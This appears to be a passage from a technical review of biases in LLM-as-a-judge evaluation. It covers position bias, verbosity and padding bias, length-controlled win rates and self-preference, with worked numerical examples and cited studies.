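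A pair can also be close for one judge and clear for another. JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, but a judge that can't solve the problem may find both answers equally plausible. In the audit, Llama 3.3 70B flipped 8% of pairs on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at finding the correct answers, flipped fewer pairs on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. We can therefore infer little about how often a judge will flip on another task from its flip rate on one benchmark.

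Ties can raise or lower the flip rate. A judge that calls nearly everything a tie will rarely flip. Asked which unlabelled advertisement did less harm to the answer's usefulness, Gemini 3.1 Pro called a tie 91% of the time and changed only 12% of its verdicts, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro called a tie 38% of the time and changed 56%. Ai and colleagues count a change from a tie to a win as a flip, so a judge that uses ties inconsistently gets a higher flip rate than if it had to pick a winner.

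Ties may also distort some of the smaller directional biases in the audit. Llama's bias on MT-Bench was 0.057, which without ties would require a flip rate of at least 11.4%, but its flip rate was 7.7%. Norman and colleagues may have measured bias and flip rate on different items, or they may have included ties in the total when calculating how often the first answer won. If they included ties, an unbiased judge that called 10% of pairs a tie would pick the first answer 45% of the time and appear to have a bias of 0.05. Ties are unlikely to explain the largest biases, since they would have to make up a quarter or more of the verdicts.

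Model size is a poor predictor of position bias. Norman and colleagues note that small, cheap models had the highest biases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.125, was far more biased than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of only 0.013, compared with 0.083 for the full GPT-5.4. Size also can't explain the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, since the same model had a bias of only 0.041 in the audit.

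The prompt may explain more. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to reply with a single letter, and Ai and colleagues asked for the choice and then a short reason. The typed decision models write no explanation, but the language models that had almost no position bias in Lukassen and colleagues' study wrote one before giving a verdict. Writing about both answers first may make a judge less dependent on their order. However, none of these studies isolates that effect, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did fairly well with the single-letter prompt.

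### How a consistent judge can be biased

A judge can have position bias and still be almost perfectly repeatable, because a repeat run normally shows the answers in the same order. If the judge always picks the first answer on close pairs, it will do so again on the next run, and its verdicts on those pairs will match.

The audit contains two such judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen had near-perfect repeatability, but its directional bias of 0.192 means that, ignoring ties, it flipped at least 38% of the pairs. Gemini had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125, so it flipped at least 25%. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, and all eight were biased.

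A position bias can make a judge more repeatable, although Norman and colleagues describe repeatability and position bias as mathematically independent. Verdicts on close pairs are the hardest to repeat, and a fixed rule such as "pick the first" settles them the same way every time. In the example above, the biased judge repeats all its verdicts and the coin-tossing judge only about 90%, so a developer who chose the more repeatable judge would get the biased one. Running that judge several times and taking a majority vote wouldn't correct the bias.

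Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a repeatability above 0.95 also check that directional bias is below 0.10. That limit is generous, because a judge with a bias of 0.09 and no ties changes its verdict on at least 18% of pairs when the order is swapped.

### Judging both orders

The typed decision models were still biased when told to ignore order, so developers have to address the bias in how they design the comparison. The most common remedy is to run every pair in both orders and declare a tie unless the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues used this rule for GPT-4.

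Judging each pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdicts disagree, doubles the number of calls and removes any advantage from position, but it also loses information. If a judge strongly prefers the second position, a slightly better answer may lose whenever it comes first. The pair then becomes a tie, which hides the judge's real but weaker preference for that answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have produced at least 794 ties on the summaries. Random changes in verdict also produce ties, but some random verdicts still count as wins. The coin-tossing judge will pick the same winner twice on about ten of the 20 close pairs by chance.

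Excluding these ties raises measured agreement with humans, as with GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench, because the remaining pairs tend to be easier. Anyone who uses this rule should report how many pairs it turned into ties. Those pairs are also good candidates for human review.

A second way to combine the two orders is to average them, as Wang and colleagues proposed. This works best when the judge gives a score or a probability. If a judge gives answer X a 0.70 chance of being better when X comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, then:

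average = (0.70 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.575

X wins narrowly, but would have tied under the first rule. Averaging doesn't have this advantage when the verdicts have no probabilities, because one win and one loss average to a half, which is also a tie.

Averaging over both presentation orders removes position bias by construction, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. When Lukassen and colleagues tried it on the typed decision models, it doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

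A very strong position bias makes the average hard to interpret. Suppose the judge gives X a 0.99 probability of winning when it appears first and 0.03 when it appears second. The average is 0.51, which looks like a toss-up. Zhang and colleagues assume that order adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between X's probability of winning and its probability of losing. Under that assumption, the average of the two log-odds is the judge's preference without the order effect, and half their difference is the order effect. Averaging the log-odds in this example and converting back to a probability gives 0.64, a clearer preference for X. This estimate will be off if the order effect isn't a fixed amount.

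Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers in their audit don't reveal the probabilities a model gives to its words, so many developers can't use them.

### Random order

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements. An evaluator can avoid this by judging each pair once and either choosing the order at random or putting each model first in exactly half of the pairs. Position then gives neither model an advantage on average.

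Individual verdicts are just as biased when the order of the answers is randomised. On a close pair, a judge that always picks the first answer still does so, and the random order only decides which model benefits. This is acceptable for a win rate over many pairs, but it is a problem if each verdict matters separately, for example when a developer uses the verdicts to choose training data.

Take the same 100 pairs, and suppose they compare model M with model N. M has the better answer on 40 of the 80 clear pairs and on 15 of the 20 close ones, so its true win rate is 55%. The judge that always picks the first answer on close pairs would give these results:

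| Procedure | Calls | M's measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
| M always first | 100 | 60% |
| M always second | 100 | 40% |
| Random order for each pair | 100 | 50% on average, give or take about 2 points |
| Both orders, disagreement a tie (half a win each) | 200 | 50% |

A fixed order can move M's win rate by 20 points. Random order and the tie rule both remove that error, but neither recovers the true 55%, because the judge's verdicts on close pairs don't depend on which answer is better. Only human labels would show that M deserved a higher score.

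The CALM benchmark always puts the better response first, as RewardBench does by default. A judge that prefers the first position would look accurate on such data. Lukassen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the pairs they took from CALM.

### Fitting an order term

With many comparisons, a developer can estimate the order effect and remove it from the final ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, v, and sets the probability that one beats another at its share of their combined strength. Ai and colleagues used a version with an order term, δ, and an allowance for ties, ν:

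P(first wins) = v₁e^δ / (v₁e^δ + v₂ + ν√(v₁v₂e^δ))

P(second wins) = v₂ / (v₁e^δ + v₂ + ν√(v₁v₂e^δ))

The remaining probability is that of a tie. The order term multiplies the strength of whichever competitor comes first. A positive δ gives the first position an advantage, a negative δ gives the second position an advantage, and a δ of zero means order has no effect. A larger ν means more ties. Fitting the model estimates the values of δ, ν and the competitors' strengths that best explain all the verdicts together.

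For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the labelled advertisements, δ was about −0.9. Since e^−0.9 is 0.41, the first of two equally good versions would win 0.41/1.41 = 29% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. In the actual verdicts, the version shown first won 37%. This share is closer to one half because the versions weren't all equally good, and a large difference in quality can outweigh the order effect.

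Zhang and colleagues fit a similar term for each judge, in a model that also estimates how reliable each human rater is. Their estimates imply that, given two evenly matched summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second about 110 times as often as the first, and GPT-4o-mini about three times as often. Including the order terms made the labels in a held-out part of the summary data about 14% more probable under the model, a small improvement in its predictions.

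Estimating an order term takes only one call per pair, but the order has to vary. If M always comes first against N, the verdicts can be used to estimate only the product of M's strength and the order effect, not each factor separately. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the estimate of a judge's bias stayed far from the true value when each pair ran in only one order, but converged to it when each pair ran in both.

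The method also assumes that the order effect is the same for every pair. In the advertising study, it varied even for one judge on one question: Llama 4 Maverick's δ for overall preference was 0.24 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.47 when they weren't. A single term for both conditions would overcorrect the labelled pairs and undercorrect the unlabelled ones. Because the term captures only a consistent preference for one position, it also can't help with a judge such as GPT-5.4, whose δ was close to zero even though it flipped 13% to 23% of the pairs. Like random order, the method corrects the ranking but doesn't change individual verdicts.

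For a small number of important comparisons, judging both orders is worth doing even though it doubles the number of judgements. For a large ranking, judging each pair once in a balanced random order and fitting a term for position bias takes fewer judgements. The developer should still judge a sample of pairs in both orders to measure the flip rate, which is how often swapping the order changes the verdict.

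### Order effects in pointwise grading

A pointwise judge sees only one answer, so there are no answers to swap, but its prompt still lists the possible scores or verdicts in some order. A rubric may run from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) or the other way round, and a pass/fail prompt has to name one verdict first. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the term "rubric order bias" for a change in scores caused by this order.

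The test is much the same as for pairs. The developer grades the same answers with the options in both orders, then reports how many grades changed and whether they moved mostly in one direction. Suppose the judge in the running example accepts 120 of 200 answers when PASS is listed before FAIL. With the options reversed, 13 verdicts change from pass to fail and three from fail to pass, so 8% of the verdicts change and the pass rate falls from 60% to 55%. The developer should also repeat the original prompt to find out how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

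In a pairwise comparison, position bias helps whichever model's answer comes first. In pointwise grading, the judge sees the same rubric options in the same order for every model, so a preference for the first option tends to raise or lower all the pass rates together. The pass rates will be wrong, but the ranking may not change, although the pass rate of a model with many borderline answers will shift more than the others.

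The developer can average over option orders here too. Two options have only two orders, while five grades have 120, but most of those would scramble the scale and might confuse the judge, so it makes more sense to use only the ascending and descending orders. This doubles the number of judge calls, and on a pass/fail question the developer must also decide what to do when the two verdicts differ.

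Keeping one order throughout is often simpler. The judge's error rates on the calibration set then include the effect of that order, so a correction based on human labels will account for it. But this works only if the prompt stays the same, including its layout. When Lukassen and colleagues rearranged the same text into a different request format, the typed decision models changed about 5% of their pairwise verdicts. A developer who reorders a rubric should rerun the judge on the calibration set before reusing the old correction.

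## Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is harder to identify than position bias because a longer answer may be better, whereas swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their content and shouldn't change the verdict. A reader would be right to prefer a longer answer about removing a wine stain if it adds a warning against hot water, but not if it only repeats its advice. People favour longer answers too, although *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wachi and colleagues, 2023) found that AI judges did so more strongly.

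A preference for longer answers counts as verbosity bias only when it exceeds what their content warrants. Nobody can measure this excess directly, so researchers use proxies, and their choice of proxy affects whether they find a bias.

### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measure is the correlation between length and verdict. For each pair of answers, Norman and colleagues subtract one length from the other, then compute Pearson's correlation between this difference and the judge's choice. A positive value means the judge tends to pick the longer answer, whether or not that answer is better.

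With human labels, we can test whether the judge favours length more than people do. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) divides the answer pairs into those where people preferred the longer answer and those where they preferred the shorter one. It defines length bias as the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

The third approach is an experiment. The researcher adds words but no information to one answer, and counts how many verdicts change.

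These measures can give conflicting results for the same judge. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers and prefer the longer one in 70. The judge agrees with them on 56 of those 70 pairs and on 24 of the other 30, so it picks the longer answer 62 times. A developer then pads the worse answer in every pair, and 12 of the judge's 80 correct verdicts switch to the padded answer.

| Measure | Result | What it suggests |
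|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length with verdict | 0.24 | The judge favours longer answers |
| Accuracy gap against human labels | 80% − 80% = 0 | The judge has no length bias |
| Padding the worse answer | 12 of 100 verdicts switch to it | The judge rewards padding |

(The correlation here uses only which answer is longer, with the longer one shown first in half the pairs.)

The correlation is positive because people also prefer the longer answer in most of these pairs. The accuracy gap is zero, perhaps because ordinary answers contain little pure padding, so the judge's bias toward padding rarely affects its choices. Comparing the judge's 62 choices of the longer answer with the humans' 70 would also be misleading, because the difference doesn't show that the judge dislikes length. Any judge that errs equally often whether people prefer the longer or the shorter answer will pick the longer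 one closer to half the time than people do.

A developer who wants a judge to match people on ordinary answers should look at the accuracy gap. If the developer uses the verdicts to train a model, padding matters more, because the model may learn to pad its answers.

The same comparison with human labels works for pointwise grading. Suppose we split the 200 answers of the running example into a shorter and a longer half:

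| | Shorter 100 answers | Longer 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 40 | 60 |
| Judge accepts | 46 | 74 |
| Good answers the judge accepts | 34 of 40 (85%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Bad answers the judge accepts | 12 of 60 (20%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

Humans accept long answers more often than short ones, so some preference for length is justified. But the judge accepts bad answers more than twice as often when they are long. It would therefore be more lenient toward a model that writes long answers than toward one that writes short ones.

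### The padded lists of MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues ran the padding test in the MT-Bench study on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list, then inserted the reworded list before the original one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

None of these judges is current. The test could detect only a preference for padding, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would have passed every time.

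### What a near-zero correlation can hide

In the 2026 audit of 21 judges, the correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench ranged from 0.0004 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias has become a much smaller practical concern and that validation under ordinary pairwise prompts no longer needs to prioritise it. They caution that they used one prompt and one measure of length bias.

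None of the 21 correlations is distinguishable from zero, because a correlation over 2,391 pairs has a standard error of about 0.02. They are even smaller than chance would usually produce. This may be partly because the judges all graded the same pairs and so shared much of their sampling error. An error in combining the two presentation orders could also shrink the correlations. If the length difference was kept in the original order while the verdict recorded the position of the preferred answer, a real preference for longer answers would cancel out. The team plan to release the individual verdicts, which would let others check.

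Padding can affect a judge's choices even when the correct correlation between length and preference is zero. Suppose the longer answer adds useful detail in 50 of 100 pairs and only padding in the other 50. A judge picks the longer answer in 35 of the detailed pairs and 15 of the padded ones. The correlation is zero because the judge picks the longer answer half the time overall, even though it favours detail and penalises padding.

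Padding can also be too rare to affect the correlation much. If only five pairs in 100 contain a padded answer, a judge could choose that answer every time, choose the longer answer in half of the other pairs, and still have a correlation of only about 0.05.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, provides a real example. He ran an expansion test on five judges in which each pair consisted of an answer and a version of it about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Flash had added elaboration but no new facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. All five judges also appear in the audit:

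| Judge | Correlation in the audit | Expansion score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the expanded answers, though their correlations in the audit were close to zero. Claude had the highest correlation of the five but leaned towards the shorter answers in the expansion test.

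The test had only 50 pairs, so chance could move a score by up to about 0.27 in either direction. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is therefore borderline, and Claude's −0.12 is weak evidence of a preference for short answers unless Claude called most pairs ties. Part of the Gemini judges' scores might also reflect a bias toward text written by a Gemini model, although this can't explain Llama's score, which was the highest.

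Expansion tests are easy to score wrongly. Soumik at first counted how often a judge picked the answer in a given position, which distorted the results because the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. He corrected this by checking which answer in each pair was longer.

### When the longer answer is better

A judge could do well on an expansion test by favouring shorter answers. Soumik therefore added a truncation test, with 25 pairs that each contained a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The judges picked the full answer in 88% to 100% of the pairs. Claude did so in 24 of 25, so it does not reject long answers indiscriminately.

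The truncation test can detect verbosity bias only when paired with the expansion test, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on truncation. A judge that picks the longer answer in both tests may be responding to length, while one that does so only in the truncation test can tell missing content from missing padding.

### Padding the better answer

Lukassen and colleagues ran a larger padding test in October 2026, using 500 maths and science questions. Each question had two correct answers, one clearly written and one deliberately muddled. GPT-4 Turbo padded the answers with redundant phrases, such as "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1" at the end of a short calculation of the pen's price.

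The study padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. These are the shares of verdicts that went to the better answer:

| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
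| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the traditional bias, shifting towards whichever answer was padded, while the five judges from 2026 shifted away from the padded answer. Those five became slightly more accurate when the worse answer was padded, so a test that padded only worse answers would have missed their bias. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 of their verdicts per 100, after subtracting the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated.

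Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias in all five judges because they assume padding should not change the verdict. That assumption is questionable, since repetition makes an answer worse and a reader might reasonably prefer a brief, somewhat muddled solution to a clear one full of filler. They collected no human verdicts on the padded pairs, so the study can't show whether the judges penalised padding more than people would. It does show that the five judges don't simply prefer longer answers.

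Results for the typed decision models in the same study were more mixed. Three of the eight had a bias when the better answer was padded. Another, Clef Flash, followed the same pattern as GPT-3.5 Turbo, becoming less accurate when the worse answer was padded and more accurate when the better answer was padded.

The expansion test found that three judges favoured longer answers, while the October test found that five newer ones penalised padding. Judges may have changed, but differences between the tests could also explain the contrast. The expansions elaborated on the answer, whereas the October padding mostly repeated it. The October prompt also told the judges to ignore length, while the expansion scores come from a minimal prompt. Running both sets of judges on both tests would separate these explanations.

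Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested whether reasoning reduces verbosity bias. They had another model lengthen the rejected answers in part of RewardBench and gave the pairs to Qwen 3 4B, a small model. It was consistent on 74% of the pairs when it answered directly and on 83% when it reasoned first. The failures were concentrated in the hard chat questions, where reasoning raised consistency from 59% to 72%. Because only the rejected answers were lengthened, this test can't show whether the model would also have rated a good answer lower for being padded.

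### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

If a judge favours length, a developer can try to remove the effect from the final score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The tested model's score is its win rate.

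Dubois and colleagues showed that answer length could easily change this score. When they asked the baseline model for shorter or longer answers, its win rate against its ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

Their correction starts with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from several factors that add up on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of a win = quality + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + difficulty

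Here, quality is a constant for each model that measures its advantage over the baseline. The length difference is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, and s is the typical spread of these differences. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so an extremely long answer has little more effect than a very long one. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects this model's results. The last term accounts for the fact that some instructions are harder for one model than for the other.

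The method then works as follows:

1. Collect the judge's verdicts on all the instructions.
2. Fit the regression to estimate the terms above.
3. Set every length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and leave the rest unchanged.
4. Calculate the predicted probability of a win on each instruction, and average these to get the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose the fit gives a quality of −0.4 and a φ of 1, and we ignore difficulty. If the model's answer is one s longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76, so the log-odds of a win are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, or a 59% chance. With the length difference set to zero, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%. The model looked better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

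With this correction, the baseline's win rate under the different length instructions varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The method works only if the length differences vary. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's quality. The same problem arises with position when one model always comes first.

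In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) later extended the approach from length to formatting. They added differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's ranking. People cast the votes there, so this "style control" adjusts for human tastes as well.

Formatting is worth including in the correction because correcting for length alone would leave much of its effect in the score. Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges favoured the formatted version by 0.40 to 0.76, on the same scale as the expansion scores. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

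### Other remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. Every prompt in Lukassen and colleagues' study included this instruction, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded padding and the 2026 judges still penalised it. The study didn't test prompts without the instruction, so it may have reduced the effect without removing it.

A developer can also give the judge a rubric of required points instead of asking it a general question about quality. For a question about the causes of inflation, the rubric might require an answer to mention excess demand, rising costs and expectations. The judge scores the answer by counting the required points that are present and correct. Repeating a point earns nothing extra, but a longer answer that covers one more required point gets credit for it. However, someone has to write a rubric for each question, and a useful point that isn't on it earns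 nothing.

General rubrics are less promising. Soumik tried one that scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. Neither this rubric nor any of his other strategies reduced verbosity bias in all the judges. Scoring completeness and depth may even encourage a judge to reward length. Jayarao and colleagues found that rubrics raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy on hard chat questions from 60% to 69%, but they didn't combine the rubrics with the padding test. A rubric of required points should work better against padding, but neither study tested this. A developer should therefore pad some answers and check that their scores stay the same.

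The developer can also use length-matched pairs, either by comparing only answers of similar length or by having a model rewrite them to the same length. Discarding unmatched pairs can leave few examples if one model usually writes much more than another, and the remaining answers may not be typical of that model. Rewriting keeps every pair but may change the quality of the answers.

Matching also leaves other biases that tend to accompany length. Zou and colleagues studied judges that compare answers to questions about an image, and found that the judges favoured the more informative answer even when it contradicted the image. In one example, the judge preferred an answer that invented a park's name over one that correctly said the image didn't show it.

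The team measured this "informativeness bias" as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark, the gap was between 41 and 60 percentage points for four judges, and it was still between 34 and 45 points after the team equalised the lengths of the answers. Length therefore explained only part of the bias, at least in these judges, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but none of the newest models.

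Their study also shows that a test set can hide this bias. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the benchmark's pairs, so judges that usually chose it were right more than 65% of the time. When the team rebalanced the data so the more informative answer was better in only half the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%.

### Does controlling for length remove quality?

The main objection to length control is that it can penalise a model for being thorough. Suppose a medical chatbot adds a correct warning about drug interactions whenever one is relevant. Its answers get longer, and both people and the judge prefer them. The regression captures only that longer answers win more often, so it attributes at least part of the improvement to length. Setting the length difference to zero then removes credit the model deserved. Length-matched pairs have the same flaw, because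 the other answer can use the space for something less important.

Dubois and colleagues' correction brought the ranking closer to human votes in Chatbot Arena. If it had mostly removed credit for real quality, the correlation with those votes should have fallen, so this is good evidence that the correction helped on balance for the models and judge they tested. But it could still be unfair to an unusually thorough model, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether the corrected win rates are right.

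With human labels, a developer can remove only the judge's excess preference for length. The developer fits the same regression to human verdicts on a sample of the pairs, and uses the human value of φ in place of the judge's. In the earlier example, the judge's φ was 1. Suppose the human φ is 0.4. For an answer longer by one s, the log-odds become −0.4 + 0.4 × 0.76 = −0.10:

| Treatment of length | Chance of a win |
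|---|---|
| No correction | 59% |
| Keep the human preference for length | 48% |
| Set the length difference to zero | 40% |

The middle figure still includes the credit that people give to longer answers for useful detail, along with any credit they mistakenly give for padding. A developer can check for this mistake by testing whether the annotators prefer padded copies of some answers to the originals.

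## Author labels and self-preference

AI judges often grade their own answers higher than other models' answers, as GPT-4 did in the MT-Bench study. If the higher grades reflect bias, a developer who uses GPT-4 to compare GPT-4 with its rivals will get a misleading ranking.

A judge might favour its own work because the work is better. It might also respond to the style of the text, either recognising it as its own or simply finding it familiar. Or the prompt may say who wrote the answer. Attribution bias is a change in the grade caused by the stated author. Different evidence supports each explanation:

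| Explanation | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| The answers are better | People and other judges also grade them higher |
| The judge responds to style | With no author stated, the judge grades its own answers higher than other judges grade the same answers, and the gap shrinks after someone rewrites them in another style |
| The judge responds to the label | The grade changes when only the stated author changes |

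A judge that favours familiar text should also favour another model's answer if it is as familiar as its own, but a judge that relies on recognition should do so only if it mistakes that answer for its own.

Suppose the judge's own model wrote half of the 200 answers in the running example:

| | Own model's 100 answers | Other models' 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 60 | 40 |
| Judge accepts | 77 | 43 |
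| Good answers the judge accepts | 57 of 60 (95%) | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Bad answers the judge accepts | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

Humans also prefer answers from the judge's own model, so quality explains part of its lead. But the judge accepts bad answers three times as often when its own model wrote them. If the prompt named the authors, the developer could remove the names and run the judge again. If the judge still accepted 20 of its own model's 40 bad answers, the cause would have to be in the answers themselves.

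### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then received one of its own summaries alongside one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, it had to choose the better summary and identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

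The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which brought both above 90% accuracy. The better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. But the training also made the models more confident in their choices, which may have raised both measures. The team caution that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

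Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity causes self-preference. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because it is built from words the model assigns high probability. Using human votes from Chatbot Arena, they found that four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and about equally whether or not the model had written the answer. This points to familiarity more than to models recognising their own text.

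They also measured a large self-preference in GPT-4. It agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers, but with only 42.5% of the votes against them. But they couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so their test of familiarity leaves out the judge with the largest bias.

Some of that gap could arise without self-preference. Humans preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons. When a much stronger model loses a vote, the answers are probably close in quality, or the voter may have made a mistake. A good judge without self-preference would also disagree with those votes more often.

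### Separating bias from quality

Later studies tried to remove the effect of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three other models. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The three other models gave them 54.5%. If they were right, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did. The majority verdict is only a substitute for human labels, and it matched the human verdict on 74 of the 100 items checked.

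Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for a preference for models from the same family. Four judges, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compared answers from all four families. No judge graded its own answers. The obvious way to measure bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The team therefore compared how different judges graded the same family:

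| Family of the answers | Win rate from the same family's judge | Average win rate from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Qwen and Yi have the same bias. It was positive for all four families, averaging 6.7 points, and adjusting for human verdicts on part of the data didn't reduce it.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per word as text from other families. When the team adjusted for predictability, their estimate of the family effect fell by 61%. This adjustment can't show that familiarity causes the preference, and the team doesn't claim that it does. The judges were also older models that picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

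Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same humorous or attractive style. After the attractive rewrite, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that the judge had been responding partly to style, although rewriting may also have made the answers closer in quality.

### When the judge can't tell which answer is right

A judge that guesses can also appear to favour its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* reports a self-preference of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model whose answers competed with those of Llama 3.1 70B. If the tiny model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it judged by tossing a coin, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 42 points.

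Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, coding and factual questions with known answers. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. (Both figures are possible because it was rarely the one that was wrong.)

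The 86% could have a cause other than favouritism, since a model that has misunderstood a problem may find any wrong answer convincing, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier experiments with a control. On questions where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the alternative, and had the judge compare the two. Self-preference is how much more often the judge favours its own worse answer than the substitute.

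| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Support for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54% | 34% | +20 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, maths | 28% | 30% | −2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | +23 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 points |

(The third column is the second minus the published difference.)

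On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and Roytburg and colleagues attribute that share to the judges' uncertainty. In their version of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than an inferior one from another source, which is the opposite of self-preference.

The average hides large differences between judges. Several of the larger Qwen models still favoured their own wrong answers, and so did most judges on the general-knowledge questions. Some of these results rest on few cases. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, had only 20 wrong answers in the maths test. The control may also remove some real bias. If a judge prefers a familiar style and the substitute shares it, the subtraction will count that preference as uncertainty. The 90% is therefore best read as the share that doesn't depend on the answer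 being the judge's own, which could include more than uncertainty.

### An experiment without writing style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST in South Korea controlled for writing style. They gave ten models the same pool of 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model selected 20 sentences as the most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. Since every model chose from the same sentences, the wording of a selection couldn't reveal which model made it.

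The models tended to select different sentences. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the others identified the model that made it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A judge could therefore in principle recognise its own selections, but only from the sentences it chose.

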